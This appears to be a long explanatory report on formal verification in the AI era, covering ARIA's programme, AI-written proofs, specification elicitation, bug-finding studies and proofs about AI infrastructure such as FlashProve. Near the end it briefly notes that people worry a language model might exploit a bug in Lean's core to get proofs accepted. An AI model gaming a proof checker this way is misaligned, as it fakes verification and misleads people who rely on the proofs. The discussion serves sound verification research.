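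Formal verification also has an urgent practical use in cybersecurity. ARIA pointed out in its call for proposals that attackers need only one chain of weaknesses, while defenders must secure every way in, and that AI is making weaknesses much easier to find. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an ARIA article, compares the possible scale of the response to the effort to repair computer systems before the year 2000. The programme has since awarded £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for further teams, which will work in eight-week cycles. A separate team will attack each verified system.

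ARIA's reasons for the change mostly concern timing. It did not report that gatekeepers had failed or that world models had proved too hard to build. Dalrymple's reason for cancelling the machine-learning part supports one of the framework's assumptions, that AI would soon be able to do much of the verification. But ARIA abandoned the second round before anyone had deployed a gatekeeper on a real grid or in a clinical trial, so the programme has not answered Dickson's objections.

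The political side of the idea has fared worse. Gatekeepers could control powerful AI in general only if nearly everyone used them, and ARIA itself now thinks timely agreement to do so is unlikely. Without that agreement, gatekeepers could still make a particular power network or hospital safer.

The new focus on cybersecurity also avoids much of what the critics found implausible. A proof about a firewall requires a model of the software, the hardware and what an attacker can do, which is far simpler than a model of biology or human behaviour. HACMS had already shown that a few verified components could protect a helicopter from professional attackers, and Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be valuable, but weak evidence that the framework works for actions in the wider world. Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and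 medical devices as the tools improve.

### Asking people what to specify

A specification for a power grid has to include an acceptable risk of shortages, which engineers cannot derive from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that society choose such limits through collective deliberation, for example as a societal risk curve, which sets a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. A country might accept one shortage a year that affects a thousand homes, but only one a century that affects a million.

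The revised ARIA programme includes research on how to make these choices. One task is elicitation, or helping people work out and express what they want. This can be difficult because much of their knowledge is tacit or spread among several people. A hospital's engineers may know how long its generators last, while only the nurses know which patients would be in danger first. One of the programme's teams, working on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes.

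Another task is aggregation, which means combining the preferences of people who disagree. Ammann mentions quantitative bargaining solutions as one approach. Suppose two towns share a grid and must agree on a rule for whose power to cut first. Each town rates three possible rules by how much better they are than having no agreement:

| Rule | Town 1 | Town 2 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
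| A | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

A and B have the same sum, although A gives almost all the benefit to one town. Under the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, the towns would choose the rule with the largest product, which is B. Doubling all of one town's ratings doesn't change the result, so the towns don't need a common scale. A town could still gain by misreporting how it ranks the rules, and Ammann notes that information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk is often partial or uncertain.

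Once the towns agree, engineers can write rule B into the specification, and a verifier can enforce it exactly. But the rule will not protect people who depend on medical equipment at home if neither town thought to mention them.

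## Proofs written by AI, 2024–2026

The gatekeeper framework assumes that AI systems will write most of the proofs, because people are too slow. The seL4 proof took around 20 person-years. By late 2026, language models were writing much longer proofs about ordinary software, the kind of work ARIA's tools are meant to support. People still have to decide what the models should prove, and several research groups now study how to check that decision.

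### How a model and a theorem prover work together

A theorem prover accepts a proof only if its trusted core can check every step, and it doesn't matter who wrote the steps. A language model can therefore propose a proof, read the error message if a step fails, and try again. For example:

    Theorem:    if a and b are even, then a + b is even
    Attempt 1:  a = 2m and b = 2n, so a + b = 2·(m·n)     rejected
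    Attempt 2:  a = 2m and b = 2n, so a + b = 2·(m + n)   accepted

Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024) describes Baldur, an early system of this kind that Emily First, Yuriy Brun and colleagues built at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with Google. They trained a language model on mathematical texts and then on proofs for Isabelle, the prover used for seL4. Baldur wrote a whole proof at once. If Isabelle found an error, Baldur received the failed proof and the error message and tried again. Together with another tool, Thor, it proved nearly 66% of the theorems in the researchers' test. Brun pointed out that language models tend to "fail silently", presenting a wrong answer as if it were right. Isabelle exposes such failures by checking the proofs.

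General-purpose models soon became useful for this work too. An engineer at the verification company Galois reports in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed him as a "project manager". Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving by hand that any transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. The company later wrote that it would not be surprised if AI agents could now do more than 95% of that proof, but this figure is an informed guess.

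The longest mathematical example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that its model Claude, working largely on its own, produced a complete proof for the theorem prover Lean in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody needs to read most of it, because the theorem takes one line to state and mathematicians can check that the Lean version means the same thing.

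The prover cannot make that last check. Suppose the file in the example above defined an even number as twice some number, without requiring that number to be whole. Then 3 would be even, because it is twice 1.5. The theorem about a + b would still be true and the prover would accept its proof, but the theorem would no longer be about even numbers. If a model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof, the prover checks only the proof, so the user is trusting the model to get the definitions and the theorem right.

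### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Some software already comes with requirements that a model can turn into theorems. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means running code on huge numbers of generated inputs and waiting for a crash. It relies on short test programs that take any string of bytes and pass it to a library's functions. A test for a decompression library, for instance, might try to unpack the bytes as a compressed file. Whoever wrote that test wanted the library not to crash, whatever the bytes were.

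Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October, describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in verifying programs. Two of its authors, Rajashree Agrawal and Jason Gross, had earlier worked on the compact proofs about small transformers. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications and then proved that the code met them. The proofs cover 239 entry points, each a place where a fuzz test begins, in 123 libraries. In Hoare's terms, each theorem has roughly this form:

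    Precondition:   the input is any string of bytes shorter than 64 MB
    Program:        the compiled test program, on a model of a RISC-V
                    processor running Linux
    Postcondition:  the program exits normally

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). An assertion is a check that a programmer writes into the code, such as "this length is never negative". The theorem covers every possible input up to the size limit, whereas a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

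The theorem prover Rocq checked the proofs, which are about machine code compiled for RISC-V, an openly published set of processor instructions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026), who works on software testing, gives two advantages of proving things about compiled code: nobody has to trust the compiler, and one model of the machine can serve for programs in many languages. But the models of the processor and of Linux must then be trusted. Most phones and servers use other kinds of processor, so they run different machine code from the code in the proofs. A proof about the RISC-V version is good evidence that the source code is sound, but it does not prove that the versions on those devices are.

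Attempting a proof can also expose bugs. Suppose a decompressor keeps a 32-bit count of the free bytes in its buffer and subtracts 1 after each byte it writes. If the count is 0, the subtraction wraps around to 4,294,967,295, and the program continues writing far beyond the end of the buffer. To prove this never happens, Claude would have to show that the count is at least 1 before every subtraction. If any path through the code reaches a subtraction with the count at 0, the proof fails at that point.

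Claude found a bug of roughly this type in decompression code, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report on the project. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, so ordinary fuzzing was unlikely to reach it. Others included an out-of-bounds read that depended on the order of file operations, a flaw in the widely used XML library libexpat, and a logic error that let a program bypass a restriction on loading files. RBC-Ukraine puts the total in the hundreds. Claude repaired bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

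The proofs are very long. They total 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and a billion according to Keles. Even the lower figure is about 750,000 lines per entry point, nearly four times the length of the whole seL4 proof. Yet the seL4 proof established much more, because it showed that the kernel does what its specification prescribes. Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of earlier proofs to lower the cost of such work.

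Anthropic emphasises that verified software can still contain bugs. The proofs cover only single-threaded programs whose library code is all in one file, and only the functions that the test programs call. The property they prove is also weak. A decompressor that returned an empty file for every input would be useless, but it could satisfy the theorem because it would never crash.

The theorems also do not cover Claude's own behaviour. Claude wrote the proofs, but they are about software that people wrote for tasks such as unpacking files and decoding images. "Does not crash" is a sensible requirement for almost any such program, and a computer can recognise a crash. No similar requirement covers a language model's answers, because a model can give dangerous medical advice without crashing.

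### Finding bugs with and without the rule

Most software rules apply to only one program. For example, a database must return every record that matches a query, and if it leaves one out, it has broken that rule without crashing. Programmers call this a logic bug. They often don't write the rule down, so anyone looking for the bug has to work it out from the code.

In December 2026, Anthropic published a study that measured how much difference knowing the rule makes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes it. The researchers collected 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from compression libraries (three from zstd and one from Brotli). Claude Mythos 5 received the code from before each repair. It had three runs for each bug and method and could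 submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if some input made the old and repaired versions give different results.

The researchers compared four methods. In agentic code review, the model reads the code, forms suspicions and tests them. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue that the code obeys its rules, without a theorem prover to check the argument. The other two methods combine the model with a fuzzer or with a symbolic execution engine. A symbolic execution engine treats the input as an unknown and works out which conditions on it lead down each path through the program.

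| Method | Found when the model had to infer the rule | Found when researchers supplied the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 in the model's reading of the code, 2 confirmed by the engine |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

With the informal proofs, the model missed 13 bugs when it had to infer the rule and none when it had the rule. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The model could evidently reason about the code well enough to find every bug, and it usually missed bugs because it lacked the specification. The researchers also reported that forming the right hypothesis from source code alone remains difficult.

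However, each supplied rule was the one that the code broke, so the model could tell from it what kind of fault to look for and often, presumably, where. Someone specifying SQLite in advance would have to write many rules without knowing which ones the code violated, and the model would have to check them all. The study therefore shows how useful the right rule is, but it probably overstates how many bugs a specification written in advance would expose.

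Twenty-one bugs are also too few for precise rates. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 18% to 62% after finding 8 of them, and would reach as low as 84% after finding all 21. The sample is not random, since 17 of the bugs come from two projects and somebody had already noticed and understood all 21. The difference between 8 and 11 is too small to rank the two better methods.

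Newer models were better at inferring the rules. When reviewing code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from memory. When asked about the bugs without seeing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled between 8 and 10 of the 10 bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. Mythos 5.2 found 5 of the 9 bugs that no model recognised and 10 of the other 12. Memory therefore can't explain all of its results, though 9 bugs are a very small sample.

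In the benchmark runs, the models also found 316 bugs that nobody had planted. The projects had already fixed or knew about 189 of them. A language model, not a person, confirmed the findings and removed duplicates. In separate runs, informal proofs exposed several dozen bugs in the Rust compiler, which is supposed to reject programs that misuse memory, and more than 100 in the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether a program can safely run inside the Linux kernel. Both are part of the trusted base of the programs they check, so a bug in either can undermine guarantees about many other programs.

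### Intent formalization

If specifications are scarce, language models could write those too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Microsoft Research, 2026) is named for the task of translating what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. Its example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. A typical model keeps one copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, but the user may have wanted to remove every number that appears more than once, which leaves 1, 3, 4. Code for either reading would look right to someone who understood the request that way.

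A specification can be as small as one example of an input and its correct output. It can also be a postcondition that the program checks each time it runs, or a logical formula that a verifier proves for all inputs. The most detailed specifications are written in special-purpose languages, and a tool can generate the program from them. Lahiri argues that engineers can choose how much to specify based on how reliable the software has to be.

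Language models already write useful postconditions. In a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, their postconditions caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool had missed. They missed the rest, so someone needs a way to tell whether a specification is strong enough. There is no standard to test a specification against, as there is for code, and Lahiri points out that only the user knows the right answer.

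He proposes testing it against examples instead. A specification should accept every correct output, which makes it a necessary condition in the sense used earlier for pedestrians, and it should reject incorrect ones. To measure how well it does the latter, a program takes an example, changes the correct output into a wrong one, and sees whether the specification notices. This is called mutation. Lahiri applies the method to a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share:

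    every element of the result is in both lists
    no element appears in the result twice

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3. Here is what happens to four wrong results:

| Wrong result | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | rejects | rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | rejects | rejects |
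| 2 | accepts | rejects |
| empty list | accepts | rejects |

GPT-4's version does not require the result to include all the shared elements, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The corrected version requires an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. Across the evaluation, automated checks found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

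Mutation would also expose the weakness of the third ACAS Xu property, which would still hold if someone changed the correct advice from a strong left turn to a strong right turn. But the method depends on good examples and on changes that resemble real mistakes. A specification that rejects every wrong output in the test can still accept one that nobody thought to include.

Another method is to have the user settle cases where the request is ambiguous. TiCoder, which Lahiri and his colleagues developed, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they give different outputs. For the shared-elements request, it might show the user the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 with the output 2, 2. If the user says that output is wrong, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated elements. In one study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 40% of AI-written programs without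 TiCoder and 84% with it. The tasks were short benchmark problems, and Lahiri lists larger systems and changes to existing code among the unsolved problems.

Users who can't read formulas could ask a second model to translate the specification back into plain language, preferably without showing it the original request. GPT-4's specification would be translated as "every element of the result is in both lists, and none is repeated". A careful reader might notice that this allows an empty result. But the experts had missed the same gap in the formal version, and a model that had misunderstood the request might describe its mistake in words that sounded like the request. Lahiri says plain-language explanations of formal properties still need research, and suggests cross-checking code, documentation and formal statements against each other.

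When the code already exists, a tool can look for a counterexample to a proposed rule. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent infers properties of Python code from the code and its documentation, then generates inputs that might violate them. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a similar system, CODE-AUGUR, which inserts the inferred rules into a program as assertions and directs a fuzzer to violate them. On two sets of known bugs, CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more than competing AI systems.

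A counterexample shows that the code and the rule disagree, but someone must decide which of them is wrong. People faced this decision with the second ACAS Xu property, and they kept the networks and gave up the rule. Even if the search finds no counterexample, the code and the rule may share a mistake, especially if a model inferred the rule from faulty code.

### Verifying the software around a model

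Proofs about ordinary software can still make AI safer, because ordinary software stores a model's weights, controls who can use the model and delivers its answers to users. In June 2026 the research organisation RAND published a survey of formal-methods experts on which parts of this infrastructure people could verify. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the survey's question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure AI infrastructure.

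Parts with exact published rules are the easiest to specify. Standards already define the format of network messages, and Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system that uses AI to turn these standards into formal specifications. A verified compiler then generates the code that reads the messages. 3DGen has done this for 20 formats. The requirement that no program can read a model's weights without permission is also clear. Someone still has to decide who gets permission, and a proof about the software would not stop an authorised employee from copying the weights.

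Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, it produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Someone using a language model over the internet can't otherwise tell which model produced the reply. The provider might have switched to a cheaper one, or an intruder might have altered the text.

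The provider first publishes a commitment, a 6.5 MB file that ties the provider to one set of weights. For each reply, the prover generates evidence that the calculation used those weights, and a separate verifier program checks the evidence. Anthropic's team used Lean to state and prove three properties of this procedure. The verifier accepts honest proofs (completeness), a false claim has almost no chance of passing (soundness), and the proof reveals nothing else the provider wants to keep private (zero knowledge).

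The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, far more than any network verifier can handle. Proofs at this scale are possible because the specification requires only that the reply come from the model's own calculation, which the weights define exactly. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. Per graphics processor, generating proofs was about 72 times slower than running the model normally, and 94 times slower under the heaviest load. At the lower figure, proving one randomly chosen reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the total computation.

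A proof of this kind does not show whether a reply is true or safe. If the committed model explains how to make a poison, that explanation also gets a valid proof. The self-proving models described earlier instead prove that an answer is correct, whatever produced it. FlashProve is useful mainly to people who have other evidence about a model. For example, an outside evaluator who has tested a model for dangerous behaviour could confirm that the public is using the same one, though the tests might have missed something.

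Anthropic also warns that the three versions of FlashProve, in the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code, may not match. People have to compare them by reading. The soundness theorem covers a slow verifier written in Lean, while a fast one written in C++ is meant for daily use. The two agreed on every test proof, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that they always agree. No formal proof covers the prover. A bug in it should not let a false claim past a sound verifier, but it could reveal private information.

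### How far cheaper proofs can go

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, takes the optimists' view that if AI makes proofs much cheaper, people can afford to verify far more software. They will also need to, because AI writes more code than anyone can review. He would rather have a model prove its code correct than read the code himself. He argues that it doesn't matter if the model produces invalid proofs, because a small, verified checker rejects them.

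Investors and experienced researchers are backing efforts to verify software with AI. Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex, has co-founded a company called &Truth to do this. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that Barrett expects the methods behind recent AI proofs in mathematics to work for software too. Metz adds that software is messier than mathematics, and that someone has to specify how an application should behave before an AI system can prove anything about it.

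Keles agrees that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but he doubts that the label "formally verified" is still informative. Readers could assume that the theorem behind a project such as seL4 or CompCert was worth proving, because the work took years, other experts reviewed it and the researchers' reputations depended on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "verified" software by a thousand. Nobody can review the theorems behind all that software as carefully, and a model can prove a trivial theorem as readily as an important one.

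He also argues that a bug report is easier to trust than a proof, because anyone can run the input that is said to make the program fail. A proof covers every input, so a mistake in the definitions, the model of the machine or the prover can invalidate it. Kleppmann's reply addresses only the proof steps. Keles notes that even there, people now consider whether a language model might have exploited a bug in Lean's core, and they increasingly use a separate tool to check new Lean proofs.

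Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved and everything the proofs depend on. He credits Anthropic and Theorem with doing this for the no-crash proofs. The Ethereum Foundation does the same for Lean proofs about SP1, a system based on RISC-V. Its list of what readers must trust includes the formal model of RISC-V, the tools that translated the code and that model into Lean, and the theorem statements. Reviewers can use such a list to see what to check, though any item on it may still be wrong.

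Keles remains optimistic about parts of a system that have a simple mathematical description. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state precisely what an engine should do, but a good seat depends on general guidelines, taste and what customers want. Making proofs easier to produce would help with the seat only where someone can state a requirement, such as the load it must bear. A chatbot's advice and a stop-sign detector's answer are both much more like the seat, for different reasons.
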